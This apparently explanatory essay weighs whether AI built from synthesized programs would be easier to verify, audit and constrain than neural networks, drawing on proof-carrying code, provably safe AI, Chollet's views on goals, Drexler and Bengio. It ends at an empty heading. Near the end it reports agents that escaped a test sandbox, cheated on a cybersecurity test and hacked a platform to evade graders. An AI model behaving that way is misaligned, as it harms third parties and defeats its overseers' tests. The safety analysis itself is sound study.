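# Would general AI built from synthesized programs be safer and easier to inspect than neural networks?

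## What an AI built from synthesized programs would consist of

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a computer program that fits a set of examples or meets a specification (a precise statement of what the program must do or must never do). It grew out of the symbolic tradition in artificial intelligence, which tried to describe the world in explicit rules, while a rival tradition tried to learn patterns from data. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, Chaudhuri's survey of attempts to combine the two traditions, concedes that learning from data has tended to win in recent years. Today's chat assistants run on neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings, or weights.

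Some researchers expect general AI, a system able to master roughly any problem a person can, to come from machines that search for explicit programs. Others would train neural networks as is done today, then convert what the networks have learned into code. Both groups hope the result would be easier to verify, audit and constrain than a neural network, because people have decades of practice reading, testing and proving things about software. Judging whether they are right requires a fairly concrete picture of such a system.

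### A small example

Program search, the simplest form of program synthesis, tries candidate programs and keeps those that pass. Suppose a user can only show what she wants a program to do, and gives two examples in which the input 2 produces 4 and the input 0 produces 0. The search uses a small language that contains the input x, the constants 0 and 1, addition and multiplication. *Towards Bottom-Up Enumeration in miniKanren via Pruning and Memoization* (Kudasov, 2026) uses the same language in its running example.

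The candidate x+2, written x+(1+1) in this language, turns 2 into 4 but 0 into 2, so it fails. The candidates x+x and x·x both turn 2 into 4 and 0 into 0, so they pass. They are different programs, since x+x turns 3 into 6 and x·x turns 3 into 9, but the two examples don't determine which one the user meant.

Every program in this language is a polynomial in x with non-negative whole coefficients. The example at 0 rules out a constant term, and the example at 2 then requires 2a + 4b + 8c + … = 4, where a, b and c are the coefficients of x, x² and x³. The only solutions are a=2 or b=1, with all other coefficients zero, so doubling and squaring are the only functions that fit, though many programs compute each one. If the language also has subtraction, x·x + k·x·(x−2) gives the right answers at 0 and 2 for every whole number k, because the extra term is zero at both, and at 3 it gives 9+3k.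 A third example, 3→9, would eliminate every member of that family except x·x, but x·x + k·x·(x−2)·(x−3) fits all three examples for every k. The same construction works for any finite list of examples, so no such list determines the program.

*From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of the field, covers the usual remedies for this problem. A system can rank the programs that fit the examples and prefer the simplest, but that doesn't help here because x+x and x·x are equally long. Or it can ask the user about an input on which the programs disagree, such as 3. Many systems do neither. Kudasov notes that they typically return the first program that passes and leave the user to add examples if she dislikes the result. His own system lists x+x just before x·x, so a user who wanted squares would get doubling. His method also discards any candidate whose outputs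 on the example inputs match those of an earlier one. This greatly reduces the number of candidates, because three levels of nesting already yield several thousand expressions but only a few dozen distinct behaviours. With these two examples, though, it would discard x·x before anyone saw it.

### The parts of a full system

A general AI of this kind would make that search one part of a much larger system. The best-known sketch comes from François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmark, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, his design has a neural network that suggests promising solutions, a symbolic search that assembles them into a program, and a shared library that grows as the system solves more problems.

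The system does each task by running one of the candidate programs, which might be x·x or ten thousand lines of code that plan a delivery route.

The test determines which candidate programs are kept, and it is the main place where human intentions enter. It can be a handful of examples, which leave the gap just described, or a formal specification such as "for every whole number x, the output is x multiplied by itself". The formal specification covers every input, so it rules out x+x. But somebody has to write it, and Chaudhuri lists constructing the right specification as one of the two broad challenges of his field, along with the size of the search.

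The library holds functions that the system has stored for reuse in new programs. It saves effort and also affects which answer the system produces. If the library already contains a function called double, then double(x) is shorter than x·x, so a rule that prefers short programs favors doubling over squaring.

The guide is the neural network or language model that determines which candidate programs the system tries first. Without a guide, the search has too many candidates to test, because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length. The system tests each program the guide suggests, so a poor suggestion usually only wastes time. But when several programs pass, the guide's ordering can determine which one the system returns.

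An outer loop around these parts sets the tasks, starts the search, runs the winning programs and decides what to keep. In research systems, the developers do most of this themselves, picking the tasks and looking at the results. A general AI would need a loop that takes on new tasks by itself and connects the results to something in the world. This part gets the least attention in descriptions of program synthesis, but it matters a good deal for safety, because a program like x·x has no effect until something runs it and uses the answer.

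### How a library grows

The historical example of library learning is DreamCoder, a system that learns to solve problems by writing programs (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020). It works in cycles of three phases.

In the waking phase, the system searches for programs that solve a batch of tasks. For a task t and a library L, it looks for the program ρ that maximizes P[t|ρ]·P[ρ|L]. When the task consists of input-output examples, the first factor is 1 if ρ reproduces them and 0 otherwise. The second factor is larger the shorter ρ is when written using the library.

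In the second phase, abstraction, the system compares its solutions, rewrites them into equivalent forms that expose common pieces, and stores a piece as a new function if doing so makes the library and the rewritten solutions shorter in total. Suppose it had solved three tasks in the tiny language above with x·x, (x·x)+1 and (x·x)·(x·x). The shared piece would become a function, say square, and the last solution would shrink to square(square(x)). In the third phase, dreaming, the system trains its guide, half on tasks it has already solved and half on problems it makes up by combining library functions at random.

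Over several cycles, DreamCoder builds new functions from earlier ones. Working on lists of numbers, it first found a way to filter a list, used that to find the largest element, and used that in turn to find the nth largest. It then sorted lists by taking the nth largest for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The sorting program needs five function calls and took under ten minutes to find. An equivalent program written in the functions the system started with needs 32 calls and is much harder to read. Ellis and colleagues describe it as "long and cryptic" and estimate that a brute-force search would need more than 10⁷² years to discover it.

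DreamCoder's measured gains were large within each domain. With a ten-minute limit, it solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems from a synthesis competition before learning and 79.6% after. It also recovered 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical data. But the domains were narrow, and the researchers supplied the starting functions and the tasks, typically 100 to 200 per domain. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025) calls the usual test problems of classic library learning, such as geometric drawings and handling dates as text, "highly simple".

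Later systems kept the idea but implemented it differently. *VeriBase* (2026) traces the work from DreamCoder to Stitch, which finds shared pieces of code with a much faster search, and then to LILO, which has a language model write the programs and automatically documents the functions. It also points out that these libraries store code but not the reusable theorems about that code needed for proofs about software, a gap that bears on safety.

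It is doubtful that language models build up libraries in this way. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) examined LEGO-Prover, a theorem-proving system whose makers credited its results to a growing store of reusable lemmas. Among 189 successful proofs by one model, the paper found only one case in which a lemma's name appeared again in another proof, and that case was absent from the final, checked version. LEGO-Prover also used about six times as much computing per attempt as a simpler baseline, and fourteen times as much with one of the models. With equal computing, the baseline did better or about as well. An earlier paper, *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024), found no direct reuse in LEGO-Prover or in another system, TroVE. These findings do not apply to DreamCoder, whose programs demonstrably call the stored functions, but an auditor who relies on a compact,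 shared vocabulary should check that the programs use it.

### How a neural network differs

Chollet contrasted neural networks with synthesized programs in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Francois Chollet*. A neural network, he said, is a parametric curve, a smooth function whose shape the weights determine. Training adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error. A synthesized program is a graph of discrete operators, and the system finds it by trying combinations until one meets the specification. On his account, training takes little compute for what it achieves, but it needs dense data and generalizes only near that data. Program search can find a general rule from one or two examples, but the number of combinations explodes.

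A neural network could learn to approximate squaring from many pairs of numbers, but it would store the skill as a pattern across its weights, with no line that reads x·x. An engineer who wants cubes can add another factor of x to the program, whereas she would have to train the network further and then test what else had changed.

Synthesized programs and neural networks are less distinct than this suggests. Chollet's own design is a hybrid, and he told Patel that some modules in the system's store could themselves be neural. In *ARC Prize 2025*, a report on the competition built around the puzzles, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) also describe weights tuned to a single puzzle as a program. One such network, CompressARC, has only 76,000 weights, but they are still numbers rather than instructions, so the hopes about safety, which concern explicit code, do not cover them.

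### Verify, audit, constrain

Verifying a system means proving that it has some property. Auditing it means reading and understanding it well enough to predict what it will do. Constraining it means limiting what it can do. People who favour program-based AI often mention these together, but each is possible without the others.

A program can be verified without being understood. A mathematician could prove that DreamCoder's 32-call program always returns a sorted list, and the program would still be cryptic. Chaudhuri describes a more extreme case, a controller that contains a neural network. A short test decides whether the controller takes the action recommended by a simple formula or the one recommended by the network. To prove the controller safe, researchers replace the network with an arbitrary choice of action and show that the controller stays safe whatever that choice is. They learn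 nothing about the network from this proof.

An auditor can likewise understand a program that nobody can verify. Chaudhuri's survey includes a synthesized program that labels video of laboratory mice. Roughly, it labels two mice as sniffing if they are close together or, failing that, if their accelerations are similar. Its accuracy is 0.87, against 0.89 for a neural network on the same task, so it is wrong about one time in eight. Nobody can prove it correct, because there is no formal definition of a sniff.

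An operator can constrain a program without reading it or proving anything about it. She can run any program, neural or not, on a machine with no network connection and stop it after a second. Conversely, a program can be readable and have a proof of what it does without being constrained. A script that deletes every file in a folder may be easy to read and come with a proof that it does exactly that, but it will still delete the files if somebody gives it access.

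Synthesizing programs from a small language automatically limits what they can do. The arithmetic language above has no instruction for opening a file or sending a message, so no program in it can do either, whatever the search finds. This protection comes from the missing instructions, not the size of the programs, and it disappears as soon as the designers add the instructions a useful general system would need to act.

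### What exists now

No general AI of this kind exists. The nearest things fall well short of it, in different directions.

Systems that search for programs in a small language work reliably on narrow jobs. Ellis and colleagues mention that Microsoft Excel includes a synthesizer for text editing. When shown that "Alan Turing" becomes "A.T.", such a system infers that "Grace Hopper" becomes "G.H."

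Language models that write code are far more versatile. Researchers at the University of Southern California raised GPT-5's success rate on exercises in the obscure language Idris from 39% to 96% by giving it the compiler's error messages and letting it try again, according to ITPro's *‘AI tools are now able to transcend their initial training’*. This process is a search in which GPT-5 guides the choice of programs and the compiler tests them. But GPT-5 is an enormous neural network, and most of the system's ability is in that network.

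A few laboratories pursue program search as a route to general AI. Chollet and Mike Knoop founded one of them, Ndea. Its first goal, according to Y Combinator's *Ndea* page, is "to merge deep learning with program synthesis".

The leading methods for solving ARC puzzles are mixed. In the 2025 competition, the best entry scored 24% on the private test set of ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version. Chollet and colleagues attribute that score to further training a neural network during the test. Entries that searched for explicit programs won paper prizes, including one in Python that built its own library as it went. On the public leaderboard, where entrants could use commercial models, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that a program-synthesis system ranked first with 72.9%. The system used language models from three companies at once to generate candidate programs.

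## The argument that explicit programs can be proved safe

The most ambitious safety case for AI made of explicit programs comes from the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they accept that neural networks are the best tool for learning, but once the learning is over, they want developers to deploy ordinary software with a mathematical proof of safety.

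The argument treats AI safety as a computer security problem. It assumes that a future AI, or a person using one, will look for any weakness and will hack about as well as the best human hackers. Companies currently train their models to behave better and then test them, but training can leave some bad behavior in place and testers can miss it. A proof covers every case, and even a superintelligent system can't do something that is provably impossible.

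### Learning with a network, running a program

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sorting a list as a simple test problem. Developers would first train a network on pairs of unsorted and sorted lists. Because a network's output changes smoothly with its weights, calculus shows which way to adjust them. A search through Python programs has no equivalent guide. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that the power of networks "comes from their differentiability, not from their inscrutability". In their view, a trained network is just one way of doing many calculations in parallel, and conventional software could do the same job about as efficiently.

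Another AI system would then use mechanistic interpretability to work out which computations the trained network performs, and rewrite them as code, a step called distillation into code. Alternatively, an AI could write the code directly, much as a physicist can write down how objects fall without knowing how her own neurons predict where a ball will land. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that a system may need human-level general intelligence before it can put all of its own knowledge into code, and some researchers think it would be too late by then.

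People would write the specification. For a sorting program, it could require that the output for every input list is in ascending order and contains the same numbers, each as many times as before. Without the second requirement, a program that always returned an empty list would pass. Tegmark and Omohundro want humans to stay in charge of writing specifications, with AI helping to spot omissions. They would start with properties that are fairly easy to state, such as nobody being able to get into a computer without valid credentials.

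An AI would then write a proof that the code meets the specification on every input. This is called formal verification, and it is extremely laborious by hand. As with programs, the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with length. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to shorten the search by splitting proofs into parts. In their simplified arithmetic, a proof of length 2n requires a search through 2²ⁿ candidates, while two separate proofs of length n require only 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. With n = 20, that reduces about a trillion candidates to about two million. The reduction depends on finding a good place to split the proof, which they think language models can help with.

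Finally, a small program called a proof checker would test whether the proof is valid, and the code would run only if the proof passed. Tegmark and Omohundro would build this rule into hardware. A graphics chip would not run code without a proof, and a DNA synthesis machine would not operate without one.

### Why nobody has to trust the AI that writes the proof

Tegmark and Omohundro would let an AI that could be careless or even malicious write both the code and the proof, "but not the proof-checker". Each step of a formal proof must follow from earlier steps by a fixed rule, so the checker only has to test the steps one by one. The checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, is about 300 lines of Python, which people can read even if the program and its proof are far too long for anyone to read. In the short recorded talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) compares finding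 and checking a proof to searching a haystack, where finding the needle is much harder than confirming that it is a needle.

If the AI writes a false proof, some step fails and the program doesn't run. If it writes a valid proof for a program meant to do harm, the program still has the property people asked for, so it can do harm only in ways the specification doesn't rule out.

This idea comes from 1990s research on operating systems. Users sometimes want to run their own code inside the kernel, the core of an operating system, where a bad program can corrupt everything else. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996), Necula and Lee had the kernel publish a safety policy and accept programs that came with a formal proof that they complied with it. They called such programs proof-carrying code. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) set out the theory in more detail, using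 the example of a short machine-code program that adds up the integers in a list. The policy required the program to read only memory it was allowed to read and to return an integer.

The programmer applies a procedure that goes through the code's instructions and produces a logical formula which, if true, guarantees that the code obeys the policy. The programmer then proves the formula, using a statement that stays true each time the program repeats its loop. In this case, the statement is that the running total is an integer and the rest of the list is still a list. The receiving computer applies the same procedure to the code that arrived and checks the proof against the resulting formula. If somebody has tampered with the code on the way, the check will usually fail. If it still succeeds, the altered program also obeys the policy.

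A digital signature gives a weaker guarantee than a proof, because it shows only who produced the code, and even trusted people make mistakes or act maliciously. With a proof, the recipient has to trust only the checking procedure and the soundness of its own policy. The recipient also needs to check the proof only once, and the program can then run without further monitoring.

However, the policy in Necula's example doesn't require the right total, so a program that always returned 0 would also pass. Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend his mechanism to cover much more than memory and data types, including requirements such as an AI never lying or inventing biological weapons. They think this has become feasible because machine learning can find proofs too complex for people to create.

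### What the proposal takes for granted

To prove a program safe, people must be able to write down the properties they care about. Mayer (2023), in *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification*, thinks this is easy for a chess program, whose whole environment consists of rules, but sees no way yet to refer to a human being in a specification, let alone to require that nobody be killed. The proof must also describe the machine accurately. In Mayer's example, a program proved to halt within a day exploits a bug in the operating system to turn itself into one that doesn't halt.

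The developers must be able to extract enough of what the network learned for the resulting code to be worth running. *Opening the AI black box*, by Michaud, Liao, Tegmark and colleagues, describes a method that automatically extracted Python code from trained networks for 32 of 62 small tasks. The proposal needs this to work for vastly larger systems, as well as AI that can find proofs about the code.

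Training must also be safe. The blogger Bayesian Investor points out that training a network means running it before anyone has proved anything about it, which seems to conflict with hardware that runs only provably safe software. Developers might avoid this conflict by proving that information can leave the training run only through the process that checks for safety. That would protect the outside world but make it harder to test a network and find out why a proof had failed.

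Tegmark and Omohundro go further and call their approach the only path to controllable general AI. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that any statement true in every model of a theory has a proof. They argue that because computers have finitely many states, a safety property that has no proof can be violated, and a powerful adversary may well find out how. Bayesian Investor accepts this if the properties are exactly the ones people need and the search for proofs is unlimited. In practice the search would stop at some point, and not having found a proof by then wouldn't show that none exists. The theorem is a good reason to want a proof, but it doesn't show that every system without a known proof is unsafe.

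### Vericoding and the export conjecture

In his later talks, Tegmark calls the coding step vericoding. A person writes a formal specification, and an AI produces both the code and a proof that the code meets the specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with vibe coding, in which a language model turns a plain-English description into code that may contain bugs. It reports success rates for vericoding ranging from 27% in one proof language to 82% in another.

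Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, uses the term for a broader plan in which the most powerful networks are never deployed. They would instead discover new algorithms and knowledge and export these as verified software. He compares them to a brilliant scientist who works out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station. People would ask for the scientist's code and verify it rather than put the scientist on board to steer.

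He conjectures that the more intelligent a system is, the larger the fraction of its knowledge it can write down as programs. Cats can't code, and people can do this for only a modest fraction of what they know. He therefore expects a system close to superintelligence to be very good at analyzing what it knows and turning it into provably safe code. If he is right, the systems people have most reason to fear would also be the easiest to replace with such code.

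The conjecture rests on an analogy between species. Vericoding success rates don't test it, because they measure how often a model can write a program for a specification it has been given, which is different from finding out what a model knows and exporting it. The conjecture also relies on the same link between intelligence and export that worried Tegmark and Omohundro in 2023. If only very capable systems can export most of their knowledge, developers have to build and contain such a system before they get the safe version. The exported fraction could also grow while leaving out what makes the network useful. For example, most people recognize a friend's face instantly, but few could write a program that does so.

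Tegmark has also suggested a way to reduce the amount of code that needs a proof. In the 2023 talk, he said that most of the trillion or so parameters of a large language model store facts rather than algorithms, and that researchers could separate the two and concentrate their proofs on the algorithms. He still has the same general aim, as the abstract of Tegmark (2026), in *Neural network interpretability*, describes AI systems that "self-export" what they have learned into formally verified code.

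### Proving things about an AI that stays opaque

Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which describes a broader family of approaches that don't need the AI to be a program. These approaches have three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a guarantee, ideally a proof, that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model.

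Sorting doesn't need a world model, because everything people want from a sorting program is in its output. A proof of safety usually does, because harm usually happens outside the computer. One of the framework's examples is an AI that works on the synthesis of DNA and proteins. The world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease, the specification would require the AI to reject sequences someone could use to make pathogens or toxins, and the verifier would have to show that the risk from a given sequence is below a set limit.

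Dalrymple and colleagues allow the AI to be a neural network that nobody understands. It can propose anything, because no output takes effect until the verifier approves it. They include replacing networks with verified code as one option, but they suspect that understanding the world may often be easier than understanding the AI. They point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy that plays chess well. To prove that a chess program makes only legal moves, someone needs to know the rules, but not why the program chooses one move over another. They regard which is easier in a given field as an empirical question.

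Explicit programs can still be used in the world model rather than in the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could describe the relevant part of the world by writing probabilistic programs, which include chance, and that human experts could audit those programs. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents should build and refine such formally analyzable models themselves as they interact with their environment.

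The guarantee depends on how accurate the world model is. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a proof shows a system is safe for n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the system is safe in reality with probability at least (1−ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37%. For the bound to reach 99% over the same period, ε would have to be about 0.00001. One remedy they propose is to run the AI for short periods and shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

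The framework therefore depends on a world model that covers every effect relevant to safety, including the behavior of people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could specify a set of things people might do, without predicting their behavior precisely, and the verifier would have to show that the system is safe for all of them. They answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by saying that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and theirs at least makes them explicit. They add that an AI dangerous enough to carry out complex plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This seems to me a weak argument for guarantees, because a model accurate enough for an attacker to find one plan that works may not be accurate enough for a verifier to rule out all of them.

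### Reading instead of proving

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues for simple models without relying on proofs. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, discusses decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret.

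Rudin compares COMPAS with a three-rule model. The model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, or has more than three priors. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two are about equally accurate. A judge can apply the three rules by hand and can see that they take sex into account and ignore how serious the current charge is. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the charge, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

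An algorithm called CORELS found the three rules through a form of program search. It looks for the list of rules that minimizes the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty, λ, for each rule. With λ = 0.01, a rule is included only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Like DreamCoder, CORELS balances how well a program fits against how long it is, but CORELS keeps programs short so that people can read them.

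Rudin objects to the common alternative, which is to keep the opaque model and build a second, simpler model to explain it. An explanation that matched the original perfectly would make the original unnecessary, while one that matches 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases those are. This objection applies less to Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, because they would run the extracted program in place of the network. The program might perform worse where it differed from the network, but people would still be reading the program that makes the decisions.

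Her case depends on accurate simple models being available. She argues that they often are when the data consist of meaningful, well-organized features such as age and number of offenses. In her own work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms she compared differed by at most 1%, and interpretable results helped her team find errors in the data. More generally, she argues that if many different models fit a set of data almost equally well, at least one of them is probably simple. For images, she points to neural networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with typical examples. These networks show which comparisons led to the answer, but they are not programs that someone could read line by line.

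Her argument also assumes that a person can take in the whole model. She cites research suggesting that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two, and three rules are well within that limit.

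## The argument that such an AI would have no goals of its own

Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs because they expect a highly capable AI, or someone using one, to look for any weakness in its restraints. François Chollet doubts that an AI would do this, or pursue any other goal, unless someone deliberately built it to. If he is right, a general AI made by program search might be fairly safe even without a proof.

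Chollet made this case in June 2024, when the physicist Sean Carroll asked him on the podcast Mindscape about the threat of AI taking over the world. He dismissed the threat, partly because general AI did not exist and, in his view, nothing then available would lead to it. He also thought it rather pointless to plan for the risks of something nobody could yet describe. But his main argument concerns what intelligence is, so it would still apply if somebody found a way to build general AI.

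### Intelligence as a conversion ratio

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and its experience into the ability to handle new situations. Stored skill doesn't count, however useful it is. If a programmer anticipates every case and writes exact instructions for each one, Chollet sees no intelligence in the program, only in the programmer.

Suppose two systems with the same starting knowledge learn an unfamiliar card game and end up playing equally well, one after 20 practice games and the other after 20,000. The first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. This comparison depends only on how much each system practiced and how well it plays, not on why it plays. A system could therefore learn every task quickly and have no preference about which tasks people give it. Chollet calls intelligence "just a pathfinding ability". It finds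 a way to reach a goal, but somebody else has to choose the goal.

Chollet argues that a dangerous AI needs several other components. It must perceive the world and act in it without human intermediaries, and it must set its own goals, which requires values. Somebody who wanted to build Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the Terminator films, would have to supply all of this and then add superintelligence. Chollet says the combination would be dangerous even without superintelligence. This seems right, since an armed robot that picks its own targets can kill people without being very intelligent.

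He concedes that people could still misuse a highly intelligent tool, and compares it to a source of energy that can provide clean power or a bomb. In an earlier interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said the risk of AI lies in mass manipulation by algorithms that maximize engagement, according to a machine-made summary on the site Summify. In that case, a company has chosen the goal and the algorithm is merely good at reaching it.

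Under this definition, intelligence and goals are different properties, but that doesn't mean engineers who build an intelligent system will never give it goals by accident. Speed and noise are also different properties, yet a fast engine may well be loud even though nobody designed the noise. Chollet's claim that danger must be deliberately engineered is therefore a prediction about how AI systems turn out, and it needs its own evidence.

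### Why program search seems to fit

Program search has three features that make Chollet's prediction more plausible for it than for other methods.

First, developers state the goal as an explicit test. A search for a squaring program might require that 2 produce 4 and 3 produce 9. Anyone can read those conditions, and the search selects for nothing else, apart from any preference for short programs. A neural network, by contrast, may behave well in training but have learned a different goal, which only shows later. Program search can go wrong in a similar way. If the only test were that 2 produce 4, x+x would pass, but an engineer could see that mistake in the code.

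Second, the search stops once x·x passes. The system then has nothing left to do, and it gains nothing by acquiring more computers or preventing anyone from switching it off.

This holds only for tests that a program either passes or fails. Chollet also described genetic algorithms to Carroll, which score every candidate, keep perhaps the best 10%, alter and combine them, and repeat. If the score is a delivery company's profit, a higher one is always conceivable, so no candidate ever passes and the developers have to decide when to stop. Chollet likes such methods because they can produce inventions that no human could anticipate, but that unpredictability is also a good reason to read the inventions before using them.

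Third, people can read the program before they connect it to anything. But a search that tests candidates on examples has to run them, so the system may have run thousands of unread programs before an engineer sees the one it selects. If the programs' language includes an instruction for deleting files, a candidate could delete some and then fail the test. Developers can isolate the search from everything valuable, or they can test candidates by proof, which doesn't require running them.

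Most of the components on Chollet's list would be in the outer loop that runs the searches. As long as people choose each task, the system's goals are theirs. But if the developers replaced themselves with a rule that always picks the task most likely to raise revenue, the system as a whole would pursue revenue indefinitely. Each search would still end, but the next would begin at once. A single search could also produce a program that pursues a goal, for example if the test rewards winning a game. Whether this happens in practice is the main dispute about Chollet's view.

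### What Chollet has said since

Chollet repeated the argument in November 2024. The podcast Machine Learning Street Talk describes him in *Pattern Recognition vs True Intelligence* (2024) as arguing that intelligence is a tool for turning information into useful models, and that what matters is how people use it.

By March 2026, some of the assumptions around the argument had changed. Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026), a Y Combinator podcast interview, covers when general AI could arrive and how much code it might need. According to Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-made summary and so only a rough guide to his words, he said it could arrive as early as 2030 and might fit in 10,000 lines of code that work on a large store of knowledge. If that is his view, it is harder for him to call planning pointless because nobody knows what general AI will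 look like.

The summary also reports that he wants systems to improve themselves without human involvement. In 2024, he had told Carroll that it would be wasteful to have an algorithm come up with research ideas, since people do this efficiently and well. He was talking then about inventing general AI, so he hasn't necessarily contradicted himself. But his safety argument relies on people deciding what to add to a system, and people make fewer of those decisions if the system improves itself.

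Chollet's puzzle benchmark has changed too. Its third version, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system into small video games without instructions. According to the summary, the system has to explore, set its own goals and plan how to reach them. In 2024, Chollet listed goal-setting among the things somebody would have to add to intelligence, but his test of intelligence now requires a form of it. The two positions may be compatible, because a player who works out how to win a game has discovered a goal that the designers put there, which is different from having values. Still, a system that is good at finding goals in an unfamiliar setting has one component of the agent he warned against.

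It is unclear whether the events of summer 2026 have changed Chollet's mind. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that choose and carry out actions in pursuit of a goal) broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In October, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) returned to his views, but the quotation was an old complaint that OpenAI had delayed general AI by five to ten years.

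Other commentators have taken similar positions. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* argues that the agents had no goals of their own, because everything they did served tasks people had assigned. They had found a way to cheat on a cybersecurity test and broke into the platform to learn how a grader might catch them. In The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*, Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, says such behavior is evidence about the developer's testing and safeguards, not evidence that the software has a will.

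The Social Europe article's test for real agency is whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. But the article also reports that a minority of the agents refused to join the attack and called it unethical, which makes the test harder to apply than it looks. Even if the article is right about where the goals came from, the agents did serious damage in pursuit of an assigned goal. They didn't need values of their own to do this, because they could perceive and act and people had given them a task. These agents were neural networks, but a synthesized program with the same access and task could cause the same kind of harm.

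### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) argues from how people develop and use AI that advanced AI need not be an agent. He objects to picturing superintelligence as one agent that maximizes some goal. He describes comprehensive AI services, a large and growing collection of systems that each perform some kind of task, such as translation. Developing new services is itself a service, so when people need an ability that no system has, the collection can produce it. General intelligence is then a property of the whole collection, and no single system has to modify itself or have a lasting purpose. Agents may still exist as one kind of product among many.

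Drexler uses the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with any goal, to point out that a superintelligent system could have a bounded goal. People more often cite the thesis to warn that such a system could have a terrible one. Bounded goals matter because of instrumental convergence, the tendency of many different goals to lead to the same subgoals, such as staying switched on and gathering resources. Drexler argues that not all goals have this effect. For example, a system that has to translate one document by noon would gain little from acquiring a second data center.

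Suppose a company scores its AI adviser by how well the company does afterwards. The adviser can then raise its score by manipulating the company's decisions. Drexler would instead have it estimate what would happen if the company took each of several actions, and list the costs, benefits and risks. Persuading anyone wouldn't improve those estimates. The test in a program search could likewise reward either good estimates or good outcomes.

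Drexler's argument does not require readable code. He accepts that deep learning may remain opaque, and he would control a service by restricting the information and resources that reach it. The many risks he lists include services empowering bad actors and making dangerous agents easier to build. He also thinks researchers need to study how to prevent a collection of services from starting to behave like an agent. He claims only that his model mitigates the problem of controlling such agents.

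### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is much more worried than Chollet. Chollet asked why anyone would want to give capable machines autonomous goals, and called it a bad idea. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, agree that it is a bad idea, but they see companies and researchers working toward it. They observe that the leading companies are trying to build agents that can do almost anything a person can. This makes it much less reassuring that such goals would have to be deliberately engineered.

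They also think an AI can develop goals that nobody intended. A network trained to predict human writing may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and training by reward may teach it to deceive. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio talks about intelligence serving bad goals, which he thinks could be people's or the AI's own.

As an alternative, Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but doesn't act. Its world model generates theories that could explain the data, and a second part answers questions by estimating probabilities in light of those theories. Both parts would be neural networks trained toward an objective whose single best solution is the correct probabilities given the data. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the system closer to that solution, whereas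 they think current systems tend to become more deceptive as training scales up.

The system could help scientists form hypotheses and design experiments. It could also check an agent's proposed actions, estimate the probability that each would cause harm, and block those above a set limit. Bengio and colleagues want precautions even for a system that only predicts. A published forecast that one candidate will win an election may discourage the other candidate's voters and so bring about the predicted result. To avoid this, they would ask the system what would happen in an imagined world where the AI doesn't exist or has no influence.

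A user could still turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to reach some goal, doing it, and reporting the result. This is the outer loop of a program-search system, with a person or a short script in the middle. A commenter on the paper's announcement similarly argued that an AI that only classifies chess moves by quality becomes a player as soon as somebody uses its classifications to choose moves.

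The same commenter objected that several world models might fit the data equally well but answer every question differently, which would leave a superintelligent system free to choose among them. This is a much larger version of the ambiguity between x+x and x·x, which both give 4 when x is 2.

A reply to the comment, written by someone who didn't claim to speak for Bengio, suggested as a rule of thumb that training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent the more it rewards outcomes in the world and the longer the period over which it measures them. Training is less likely to do so when it evaluates only the system's outputs. By this standard, searching for a sorting program is close to the safest kind of training, and searching for a program that maximizes a company's share price is close to the most dangerous.

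### What each argument rests on

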